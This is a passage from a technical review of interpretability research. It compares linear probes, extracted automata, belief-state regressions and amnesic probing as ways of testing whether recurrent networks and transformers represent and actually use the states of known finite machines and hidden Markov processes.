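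Which algorithm a model learned depended much more on its architecture and pretraining than on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one if they were trained from scratch. Li and colleagues found the reverse in a version of the task with instructions in English, such as "swap positions 2 and 3". There, the pretrained Pythia model left parity-associative traces, and the one trained from scratch looked more like it used the associative algorithm. They caution that a model using an algorithm must leave that algorithm's traces, but a model that leaves them may be doing something more complicated.

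### Random switching without one region per state

Recurrent networks, which carry one activation forward from step to step, can also work differently from the machine they imitate. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce the outputs of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The networks received only random noise as input, and were trained by comparing whole batches of their output sequences with batches from the target model.

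Torre and colleagues found a single resting point, although one might expect such a network to have a separate one for each state, with noise moving it between them. Without noise, the activations converged to this point from every starting position tested. With noise, they circulated along a closed orbit whose size grew in proportion to the variance of the noise. They moved slowly through regions of the orbit where one output was most likely, then passed through a zone where the noise could trigger a fast move to the next slow region.

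The clearest mismatch came from target models with two to five states in a chain. The state at one end mostly emits one symbol, the state at the other end mostly emits another, and the states between them emit mixtures. Networks trained on longer chains produced the intermediate probabilities by changing how the output layer maps the orbit to outputs, without forming additional slow regions. For target models in which every state connects to every other, or in which the states form a ring, the networks developed several orbits linking different pairs of slow regions, so more of the discrete structure was visible.

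Clustering the activations of a network trained on the five-state chain into five regions would produce a table of transition probabilities between them, which might fit the outputs well. But at least some of the boundaries between regions would cut through continuous motion where the network's dynamics have no division. Kolen's worry about measurement therefore applies to a network that shows no sign of chaos, since its activations all converge when there is no noise.

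Torre and colleagues judged the imitation by four summary measures, such as how often each output follows each of the others. A network could match all four without reproducing the exact probability of every long sequence, and a process with fewer states than the target might be enough to match them. It is therefore still unclear whether a network that matched the five-state chain exactly would need five distinguishable regions.

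## Probes and extracted states compared where the true states are known

A researcher who generates the training strings from a known machine can check both methods against it. The probe's labels are then certain, and the extracted automaton can be compared with the correct one. A probe that identifies the right state at every position still hasn't recovered the machine. It must also capture which state comes next, a requirement called transition preservation.

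### Decoding accuracy and transitional accuracy

Michalenko and colleagues score the two requirements separately. Let $q_t$ be the true state after $t$ symbols of a string $w$, $h_t$ the network's activation at that point and $x_{t+1}$ the next symbol. The decoder $f$ turns an activation into a state, and a function $\alpha$ merges states into groups (without merging, $\alpha$ changes nothing). Over a set $D$ of test strings, decoding accuracy is

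$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{w \in D} \frac{1}{|w|} \sum_{t=0}^{|w|-1} \mathbb{1}\left[\alpha(f(h_{t+1})) = \alpha(q_{t+1})\right]$$

and transitional accuracy is

$$\phi = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{w \in D} \frac{1}{|w|} \sum_{t=0}^{|w|-1} \mathbb{1}\left[\alpha(f(h_{t+1})) = \alpha(\delta(f(h_t), x_{t+1}))\right]$$

where the bracket counts as one if the equation inside it holds and as zero otherwise. The true state appears only in the first formula. The second compares the state decoded after a symbol with the state that the automaton would reach from the one decoded before it.

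When states are not merged, high decoding accuracy guarantees high transitional accuracy, because each decoding error breaks at most two transitions. Merging removes this guarantee. For example, suppose the states of the machine that counts a's modulo four are merged into "low" (0 or 1) and "high" (2 or 3), and a decoder always identifies the right pair but names the smaller number in it. Its decoding accuracy for the merged states is perfect. But when the true count is 1, the decoder gives 0, and from 0 another a should lead to 1, which is low. The network moves to 2, which the decoder reads as high. Half of all a's fail in this way. A decoder that always named the wrong member of the pair would fail at every a, so on strings of a's it would have 100 per cent decoding accuracy and zero transitional accuracy.

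### Five hundred languages

Michalenko and colleagues drew about 500 random regular expressions, built the minimal automaton for each (with up to 14 states) and trained a recurrent network to recognise each language. Each training set had 1,000 strings, half of them in the language. They made the other half from accepted strings, either by swapping characters until the string no longer belonged or by shuffling all its characters, so the networks had to learn to reject near misses as well as strings that were obviously wrong.

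They then compared two linear decoders with several nonlinear ones, including neural networks of different sizes, and found no significant difference. All the decoders did worse as the automata grew, and their accuracy on the states of the minimal automaton was generally not very high. The linear decoders' flat boundaries did not cause the low accuracy, since curved boundaries didn't help.

Decoding accuracy improved when the researchers merged some of the states. Their algorithm tries every pair, merges the one that gives the highest decoding accuracy, and repeats until two groups remain. In a language of simple email addresses, it first merged two states in which the automaton is reading a run of the letters a to d at different places in the address. In a language of dates, it mostly merged states that correspond to the same position in the string. A few mergers were usually enough to reach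 90 per cent decoding accuracy, and transitional accuracy was also high at that point.

Any classification gets easier with fewer classes, and with only one class both scores are 100 per cent whatever the network does. Michalenko and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their algorithm with random mergers. Their algorithm gave higher accuracy at the same number of mergers and needed fewer mergers to reach 90 per cent. Networks of different sizes also produced the same first few mergers.

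This baseline only partly answers the objection. The algorithm picks each merger for its effect on accuracy, so it will beat a random choice whenever the decoder confuses some pairs of states more than others. That could happen even in an untrained network. Transitional accuracy is a more independent check, because the algorithm doesn't use transitions to choose mergers.

If the networks themselves merged these states, giving them the same activation, they would have to misclassify some strings, because any two states of a minimal automaton have a distinguishing extension, a continuation that is accepted from one state and rejected from the other. So either the networks make such mistakes or their activations differ in a way that the decoders missed. Michalenko and colleagues favour the first explanation, because even an oversized nonlinear decoder never fitted its own training data perfectly.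 That explanation is plausible for networks trained on 1,000 strings each, since a training set may contain hardly any of the continuations that separate two similar states.

### Continuations as a test of state

Vafa and colleagues leave activations aside and look at what a model allows after a given prefix. They count a continuation as allowed if the model gives every symbol in it a probability above a threshold, which is 0.01 in their main tests. Suppose a taxi at one corner can go north and then east, while a taxi at another corner can go north but then finds no street to the east. The continuation "north, east" separates the two corners, and its first step alone does not. The set of all such minimal separating continuations is the Myhill-Nerode boundary between two states, and it gives two tests:

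- Sequence compression takes two prefixes that lead to the same state. The true boundary is empty, so the pair passes only if the model allows the same continuations after both.
- Sequence distinction takes two prefixes that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model also separates. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that really does separate the states.

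Neither score rises when two states allow the same moves for a long time. That overlap made random guessing look so good in the Connect Four variant.

Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination. One model was trained on shortest paths, one on shortest paths after the map's distances were randomly altered, and one on random walks. They also fitted a linear probe for the current intersection to each model's last layer.

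| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The probe scores 0.10 on the untrained model, so the information it reads from the trained models comes mostly from training. Yet the two models trained on shortest paths nearly always treat two routes to the same place as leading to different places. The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly but fails to recognise half of the pairs of routes that lead to the same state.

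Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes and found impossible streets and flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they corrupted routes from the true map at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. As a more practical test, they forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with the least likely legal turn. With one turn in ten replaced, the shortest-path model completed a valid route only 6 per cent of the time. The random-walk model still completed one 51 per cent of the time with three turns in four replaced.

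Two transformers trained on the board game Othello, one on synthetic games and the other on championship games, did about equally well on legal moves and on probes for the board. The model trained on synthetic games also passed the compression and distinction tests and continued to play almost perfectly after forced moves, while the model trained on championship games failed all three tests. Language models of the time did poorly on the tests when given seating puzzles, in which a state is the set of arrangements still possible. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression.

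*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, a paper from 2025, moves the two tests inside the network. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studies transformers that write out intermediate steps, and compares the sets of neurons $N$ and $N'$ that two prompts activate:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{|N \cap N'|}{|N \cup N'|}$$

For two prompts that lead to the same state, the paper measures compression, which is the number of neurons both prompts activate divided by the number that at least one activates. It should be near 1. If each prompt activates ten neurons and they share eight, compression is 8/12, or 0.67. For prompts that lead to different states, the paper subtracts this overlap from 1 to get distinction. These scores test whether the activations depend on the state alone, but like a probe, they don't show that the outputs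 depend on those neurons.

### A faithful map behind the failures

The taxi results don't show whether the random-walk model goes wrong because its map is bad or because it loses its place on a good one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's activations and concluded that its map is good. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position at least nine times out of ten by finding the nearest average activation.

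Beckmann and colleagues also tested the streets, which are the transitions of this machine. They trained a separate linear probe for each compass direction to predict which intersection a move would lead to, including moves that the taxi didn't make. They tested the probes at intersections left out of training, so the probes could not simply have memorised the map. The probes were right 89.2 per cent of the time, against 0.03 per cent with shuffled targets. In a second test, the researchers added the activation direction for one intersection to the model's activations, fed in a move, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most at the next position. Out of 4,516 candidate intersections, the correct one ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. This test is much closer to transition preservation, because the model, not the probe, carries out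 the step.

Models fail the compression test because the rule for passing is strict. For each pair of prefixes, the test samples 30 continuations after one prefix and requires every symbol in all of them to clear the threshold after the other prefix. If each continuation has 80 moves, that makes 2,400 predictions. A model that fell short on one prediction in a thousand, independently each time, would pass only 9 per cent of pairs.

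Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of prefixes. Both prefixes decoded to the correct shared intersection in every pair, yet 94 pairs failed. They then kept two 12-move routes to each of 60 intersections and changed only the destination. When the goal was one to four moves away, 98.3 per cent of pairs passed, but only 16.7 per cent did when it was more than 60 moves away. The starting position decoded correctly in 419 of the 420 combinations. The failures therefore arise later in the ride, when the model has made many moves and is still far from its goal, a situation that is very rare in its training data. The signal for the true position weakens there, and because the directions for different intersections overlap, a wrong one can dominate. Adding the correct intersection's direction after every move raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691, but almost a third of pairs still failed.

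A low compression score correctly shows that the model allows different continuations after equivalent routes, but it isn't good evidence that the model confuses the two routes when they end. The original verdict is better supported for the two models trained on shortest paths. By Beckmann and colleagues' measure, only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections were reliably decodable in those models, and the street probes were right 23.5 and 12.2 per cent of the time. The probe accuracies in the table are much higher, at 0.91 and 0.92. Part of the difference may come from the different decoders, and part from averaging over positions, which gives busy intersections more weight than quiet ones.

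Training can also target transitions directly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes training a transformer to predict its own next activation as well as the next symbol, and reports a compression score of 0.71 on the taxi data, the highest of the methods it compares. Beckmann and colleagues trained two small models on random walks, one with the extra objective and one without. The extra objective improved the street probes from 81.9 to 94.8 per cent, but compression only from 0.523 to 0.556. Better transitions inside the model therefore made its continuations agree only slightly more.

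### Belief states

A taxi's position is certain once its moves are known, but an observer who sees only the symbols from a hidden Markov model can at best assign each hidden state a probability. Together, these probabilities are called a belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that a model trained to predict the next symbol should represent belief states, because an ideal predictor needs them.

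If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ is the matrix of probabilities for emitting symbol $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, the belief after seeing $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The denominator is the probability of seeing $x$ at all, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

One of their examples is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three stages a probability of one third. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. The second stage always emits a 1 and the third does so half the time, so the process is now twice as likely to be about to emit its random bit as to be about to start again. If the next symbol is also a 1, the process must be about to start again, because a new round would have begun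 with a 0. If the next symbol is a 0, the observer gives even odds to the following symbol being a 0 or a 1. The odds were also even before the first symbol, but the observer's beliefs about the current stage differ between the two cases and lead to different predictions later on.

Beliefs extend the idea of a state to uncertain processes. A belief and a symbol together determine exactly one next belief, so the beliefs form a deterministic machine, but that machine may need infinitely many states. When it does, an extracted finite automaton can only approximate it, while a linear regression can predict the probabilities directly without listing the beliefs.

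Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with 64-dimensional activations on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The possible beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal inside that triangle, and a linear regression from the last layer's activations to the beliefs reproduced it closely. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the regression couldn't have produced the fractal by itself.

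A second process emits two random bits and then their exclusive or, which is 1 if the bits differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about its state, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. These beliefs could be read linearly from all the layers joined together, but not from any single layer. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The model had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later symbols, as the definition of a state requires. Joining layers gives the regression more inputs, but that alone would not explain why its error fell as the model's predictions improved.

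Shai and colleagues say they didn't test whether the model updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule. They also mention a transformer that someone else built by hand for the second process. It predicts perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so a linear probe can fail on a model that behaves optimally.

A regression can fit almost perfectly without finding the directions that the model uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted two regressions to the activations of the transformer trained on Mess3, one ordinary and one with a penalty on large weights. The ordinary regression decoded the beliefs about 40 times more precisely, but shifting the activations along its directions hardly changed the model's predictions. Shifting them along the penalized regression's directions changed the predictions mostly as a change of belief should. Over 90 per cent of the ordinary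 regression's weight was on a direction in which the activations barely vary.

Work on larger language models has asked how much of a probe's fit comes from the model having learned the process. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trains a model on documents whose content depends on eight hidden states in a ring. A regression could read the ideal observer's beliefs from the model's activations. For a control model that had seen the eight states just as often, the $R^2$ came within about 0.08 of the first model's, and the paper attributes the difference to knowledge of which state follows which. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives hidden Markov sequences to existing models, including Qwen3.5-9B, and finds that the beliefs are highly decodable even though the models' outputs match those of a simpler process with a shorter memory.

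### Markovian Circuit Tracing

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X) applies a belief probe, state extraction and interventions to the same set of models. These are transformers trained on hidden Markov models with four hidden states and six symbols. The transitions between hidden states were the same in every condition, and only how much a symbol reveals about the hidden state varied. The first state emitted its most frequent symbol 78 per cent of the time in the easy condition, 45 per cent in the medium one and 24 per cent in the hard one. Each condition had five models with different random seeds, for fifteen in all.

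The models were very small, with two layers and activations of 64 numbers, and they were trained briefly. They learned from 1,200 sequences of 40 symbols, in batches of 256 sequences and with at most 30 passes through the data, so none can have had more than about 150 updates. Training stopped once a model's loss came within 0.02 nats per symbol of an ideal predictor's (a nat is about 1.44 bits). All fifteen models met this criterion, but in the hard condition a model that ignored its input and predicted from the overall symbol frequencies would have met it too. Based on the published probabilities, knowing the hidden state exactly would improve on those frequencies by only about 0.019 nats.

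The probe is a regularised linear regression from activations to the ideal belief about the current hidden state, before the model sees the current symbol. For extraction, Abdullah X grouped the activations into as many clusters as there are hidden states. He then used the true states on part of the data to decide which state each cluster represents, so the procedure could not have found and named the states without this information. The table gives results on separate test sequences, with errors measured as KL divergence (lower is better).

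| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief probe, $R^2$, trained | 0.925 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
| Belief probe, error, trained | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 |
| Belief probe, error, untrained | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 |
| Belief probe, error, last four symbols only | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.0004 |
| Transition error, trained | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition error, untrained | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
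| Transition error, shuffled clusters | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Transition error, random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

The probe shows no reliable gain over untrained models in any condition, so an $R^2$ of 0.925 is not strong evidence that training taught the model to track beliefs. A regression on the last four symbols does as well or better without any network. This makes sense because the hidden state changes so often that older symbols carry little information about it, and an untrained transformer already passes recent symbols along. The errors in the hard condition are tiny because the beliefs there hardly vary, so even a constant guess would be close. Measuring selectivity would help little here, since the problem is information in the input, not the probe's capacity.

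In the medium condition, training lowers the error in the transitions by 0.049, and it does so for every seed. In the easy condition, the trained models' advantage of 0.006 is well within the variation between seeds, and in the hard condition they do no better than random states. Abdullah X added this comparison with untrained models after the main results were in and labels it post hoc. Probing, however, showed no effect of training on these same models. A likely reason is that a regression can pick out a direction even if the activations vary little along it, while clustering depends on distances, which mostly reflect the directions of greatest variation. Training may have made the states more prominent without adding information about them.

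Even an ideal observer could not have a transition error of zero, because a sequence of its guesses doesn't follow the same transition probabilities as the hidden states. In the easy condition, the best possible guess of the hidden state is right only 55.7 per cent of the time, and the clusters are right 49.1 per cent of the time. The transition error therefore depends both on how well the clusters match the ideal observer's guesses and on how well those guesses can match the hidden states.

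The clusters can also be checked without knowing the true states. If they are states, the current cluster should help predict the next one, and the previous cluster should add nothing more. In the easy condition, knowing the current cluster improved prediction of the next by 0.104 nats, and also knowing the previous one added another 0.011. In the medium condition, the gains were 0.032 and 0.005 nats. In the hard condition, neither gave a meaningful gain. The clusters in the easy condition therefore behave roughly like states, but they leave out a little of the relevant past.

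The interventions test whether the outputs depend on the clusters. A swap replaces the model's activation with one from another sequence, taken from either the same cluster or a different one, and measures how much the prediction changes. Forcing replaces the activation with the average activation of a cluster and measures the distance between the resulting prediction and the symbol probabilities of the hidden state that the cluster stands for.

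| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, change with a donor from the same cluster | 0.0087 | 0.0073 | 0.0010 |
| Swap, change with a donor from a different cluster | 0.2356 | 0.0795 | 0.0030 |
| Forcing, distance from target with no edit | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Forcing, distance with the correct cluster | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Forcing, distance with a wrong cluster | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

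In the easy and medium conditions, both interventions have the effects expected from the clusters. Activations within a cluster are nearly interchangeable, and forcing the correct cluster moves the prediction towards the correct target, while forcing a wrong one does not. In the hard condition, forcing a correct or a wrong cluster improves the prediction almost equally, so which state is forced makes no detectable difference. Swapping still has a small effect for all five seeds.

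Forcing could not have reached the target exactly, because the target is based on complete certainty about the hidden state. The largest transition probability in the matrix is 0.70, so before seeing the current symbol, even an ideal observer never gives any hidden state more than a 70 per cent chance. An average of natural activations cannot represent more certainty than that.

These interventions also may not show that the model carries the state forward from one symbol to the next. The edited activation is labelled resid_post_1, which in the usual numbering from zero means the output of the second and last layer. If so, only the output layer uses it, and a swap gives the model the donor's prediction. The result then shows that prefixes in the same cluster lead to similar predictions, but no later position uses the edited activation. An edit after the first layer, followed by several more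 symbols, would test whether the model carries the state forward.

Abdullah X repeated the analysis with a second transition matrix, again post hoc. The error was 0.158 in the easy condition, 0.324 in the medium one and 0.466 in the hard one, where random states had a lower error of 0.408. Recovery therefore worsens as symbols reveal less, as it did with the first matrix. The reported comparison for this matrix has no untrained models, so the evidence that training improves recovery in the medium condition still comes from five small transformers and a single process.

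## Information that can be decoded but is not used

Abdullah X's belief probes did about as well on untrained transformers as on trained ones, so a probe can decode a variable from a network's activations even if training did not put it there. A probe can also decode a variable that the trained network never uses. Two very small networks show how this happens.

### Two networks for the even-a's language

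Let $p$ be +1 if the input so far contains an even number of a's and −1 if it contains an odd number, and let $r$ be the same for the b's. Networks A and B each store two numbers, and both accept exactly the strings with an even number of a's. Network A stores $(p, r)$ and outputs $p$. Network B stores $(r, pr)$ and outputs their product, which equals $p$ because $r \times r = 1$.

| Number of a's | Number of b's | Network A | Network B | Verdict |
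|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) | accept |
| even | odd | (+1, −1) | (−1, −1) | accept |
| odd | even | (−1, +1) | (+1, −1) | reject |
| odd | odd | (−1, −1) | (−1, +1) | reject |

A linear probe reads $r$ perfectly from network A, and the decoded values follow the right transitions, since every b flips them and every a leaves them unchanged. But no output depends on them. After "ab", network A holds (−1, −1). Suppose a researcher changes the second number to +1 and then feeds in "ba". The value of $r$ ends at −1 instead of +1, but $p$ still goes from −1 to +1, so the network accepts with or without the edit. The edit doesn't change the output for any other continuation either.

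Clustering network A's activations gives four states, one for each combination of parities, and minimisation reduces them to Even and Odd. L\*, which uses only the outputs, finds the same two states directly.

Network B causes the opposite problem for a probe. A linear classifier gives each point a score $s(x, y) = ux + vy + c$ and accepts if the score is positive. For network B's four points,

$$s(1, 1) + s(-1, -1) = 2c = s(1, -1) + s(-1, 1)$$

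The left side adds the scores of the two points that the classifier should accept, and the right side adds the scores of the two it should reject. If the classifier got all four right, the left side would be positive and the right side would not. The two sides are equal, so it can get at most three right. A fitted probe will usually do worse. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear predictor cannot improve on a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. If the four points are equally common, both classes have mean (0, 0), so logistic regression does no better than a constant guess, which is right half the time. Clustering still finds the four points, and minimisation again reduces them to Even and Odd.

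This failure requires strings of both even and odd length. The numbers of a's and b's add up to the length, so $pr$ is +1 at every even position and −1 at every odd one. This means that $p$ equals $r$ at even positions and $-r$ at odd ones. A researcher could therefore decode $p$ perfectly from network B by training a separate probe at each position, but not by training one probe on all positions together.

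### Merging by output

Probes can find information that the network does not use and miss information that it does. Extracting an automaton from activations also picks up unused distinctions, but minimising the automaton removes them. If the minimal automaton is known, it can be used to filter a probed variable in the same way. When the variable differs between two prefixes that reach the same state, that difference cannot affect the outputs. For example, if the states Even and Odd track the parity of the a's, both parities of the b's occur in each state, so the parity of the b's is entirely unused. A count of the a's modulo four is only partly unused, because the difference between 0 and 2 never affects the outputs but the difference between 0 and 1 does.

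Whether information counts as unused depends on which outputs the automaton has to reproduce. If network A also output the parity of the b's at the end of the string, none of the four states could be merged. A language model almost never gives exactly the same token probabilities for two different prefixes, so merging states by output requires a tolerance for small differences.

Merging also does not show which numbers a network needs. In network B, changing the first number alone flips the verdict, even though a probe would label that number "parity of the b's" and minimisation would discard that parity as unused. To change only the parity of the b's, a researcher would have to flip both numbers, which leaves the verdict unchanged.

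### Properties that the task did not require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether high probing accuracy means that a model needed a property during training. They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this control dataset, so it cannot help a model choose among the three answers. They built two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and the other with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on samples of the full data of the same size.

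They then probed the sentence vectors for each property, using a classifier with 200 hidden units. To prevent memorisation, they used different words to carry the property in the probe's training and test data. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Property | Constant in training | Varied in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 78.4–82.8 | 80.4–82.9 |
| Subject number | 75.7–79.5 | 76.6–81.5 |
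| Object number | 72.4–75.5 | 72.7–76.1 |

The ranges cover four architectures and are nearly the same whether or not the property could help with the task. Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on the full dataset, accuracy for tense fell from 75–84 per cent to 60–63 per cent, which was still above chance. With random word vectors, accuracy was 61–64 per cent both for models trained on past-tense pairs and for their comparison models.

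These results show that probing accuracy is a poor guide to what a task requires, but they don't show that the models trained on varied data did not use tense. The control datasets were also not perfectly constant, because their labels came from an automatic parser that agreed with the established labels on only 88 to 89 per cent of sentences.

A synthetic task from the same paper is closer to state tracking. A recurrent network was given two strings of a's and b's and had to classify whether they began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c after the first letter in half the strings, chosen at random. Whether a c has occurred is the state of a two-state automaton, and it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still decode whether a c had occurred, with accuracy well above chance. The probe's accuracy was lower for smaller networks, although they did the main task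 equally well, so spare capacity may explain part of the effect. Part of it may also not depend on training, since even recurrent networks with random weights retain traces of their input.

### Removing a property and watching the outputs

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a more direct test. If a model uses a property, removing the property from its activations should make its predictions worse. Their method of removal is called iterative nullspace projection:

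1. Train a linear classifier, with weights $W$, to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project each activation onto the directions that the classifier ignores, which gives an edited activation $h'$ with $Wh' = 0$.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and remove its directions too. Repeat until a classifier scores within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the model and compare its predictions with the original ones.

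Any edit can damage a model, so researchers who remove a property from a model's representations also test the effect of removing the same number of random directions. They require the targeted removal to do more harm than the random one before concluding that the model uses the property. They also supply the true labels as extra input and retrain the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label information is enough to explain the damage.

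They applied this to BERT's last layer, just before the output layer. The percentages below are for unmasked text, in which BERT sees the word it has to predict.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words correct before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
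| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but removing this information from the model makes its predictions very slightly better. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy has almost no correlation with how much removing a property harms the predictions.

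The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer on unmasked text. On masked text, where BERT has to predict a hidden word, removing phrase-boundary information at the last layer lowered performance by one or two points. Removing it in the middle layers had a larger but still small effect. A probe can therefore find a property at a layer where the model does not use it, because the model used it in an earlier layer.

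The direction of the changes is stronger evidence than their size. After part-of-speech information was removed, BERT often replaced grammatical words with content words, for example "and" with "rotate". Among the 12,700 masked determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks that Elazar and colleagues examined, BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 before the removal and 3,982 afterwards. Losing part-of-speech information would be expected to cause this kind of error, but general damage to the model would not obviously do so.

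### What removal takes away and what it leaves

Removing 738 directions from activations of 768 numbers leaves very little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests and compared iterative projection with two methods that change the activations less. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the mean activation for that label and the mean of the rest. LEACE makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that gives every label the same mean activation. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT still predicts correctly, with the result for random removal after the slash.

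| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

By Elazar and colleagues' rule, iterative projection gave no evidence that BERT uses two of the three properties, because random removal did more damage than targeted removal. Two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE, do support their conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but the effects are much smaller. For grammatical relations, the loss is 85 points with iterative projection, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Even 15 may be too high, because mean projection and LEACE reduce a probe for grammatical relations to the same accuracy, 14.3 per cent, so the extra loss must come from something else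 that mean projection removes.

More careful removal doesn't help if two properties always occur together. Suppose a researcher collects activations from network A only after strings of even length, where $p$ and $r$ are equal. The activations are then (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and removing the parity of the b's moves both to (0, 0). This destroys the verdict, so the network appears to use the parity of the b's even though it doesn't. The controls don't expose the mistake, because removing a random direction would leave every verdict intact in three quarters of cases, and supplying the parity of the b's restores the verdict because it equals the parity of the a's. Sampling strings of both even and odd length would avoid the problem.

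In natural text a researcher often cannot break such correlations. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) gives the example of a few verbs whose dictionary form largely reveals whether they are singular or plural. Even if an edit removes exactly the direction that encodes number, the rest of the activation still carries information about number through the verb's identity. Removing all the information about number would require removing the verb's identity too.

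Removal can also miss information that the network uses. In network B the two verdicts have the same mean activation, so LEACE finds nothing to remove for $p$ and the outputs do not change. Network B uses $p$ even though a linear probe for it scores at chance, which contradicts Elazar and colleagues' claim that a model cannot use information on which a probe scores at chance. *LEACE* states the condition more carefully, requiring probes that are expressive enough relative to the model. Network B multiplies two numbers, which no linear probe can do. Removing $r$ sets the first number to zero and destroys the verdict, so the method would suggest that the network uses the parity of the b's and not that of the a's. The random control does help here, because removing any other direction gives every string the same verdict or none.

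Later layers of a real model can also recover information that a linear edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. The edited activations still identified many of the words in some form, and a word usually reveals its part of speech. If such an edit has little effect on the outputs, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

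Some newer methods also remove nonlinear traces. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects activations onto fewer dimensions and finds that the property becomes steadily harder to recover as the number of dimensions falls, so thorough removal again risks losing other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removed gender from representations of short biographies and tested the result with three kinds of nonlinear probe. The probes recovered gender at most 3.1 points better than a constant guess, while accuracy for the person's profession stayed between 73 and 75 per cent. On another dataset, the removed property could still be decoded at about seven points above chance. These methods would answer the objection from network B, but not the one from correlated properties.

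### Tests for disuse in trained transformers

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, looked for variables that can be decoded but are not used, in a setting where the true states are known. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets of 20 to 40 types. To choose the right closing bracket, a model needs the type of the latest bracket that is still open, but not the depth (the number of open brackets).

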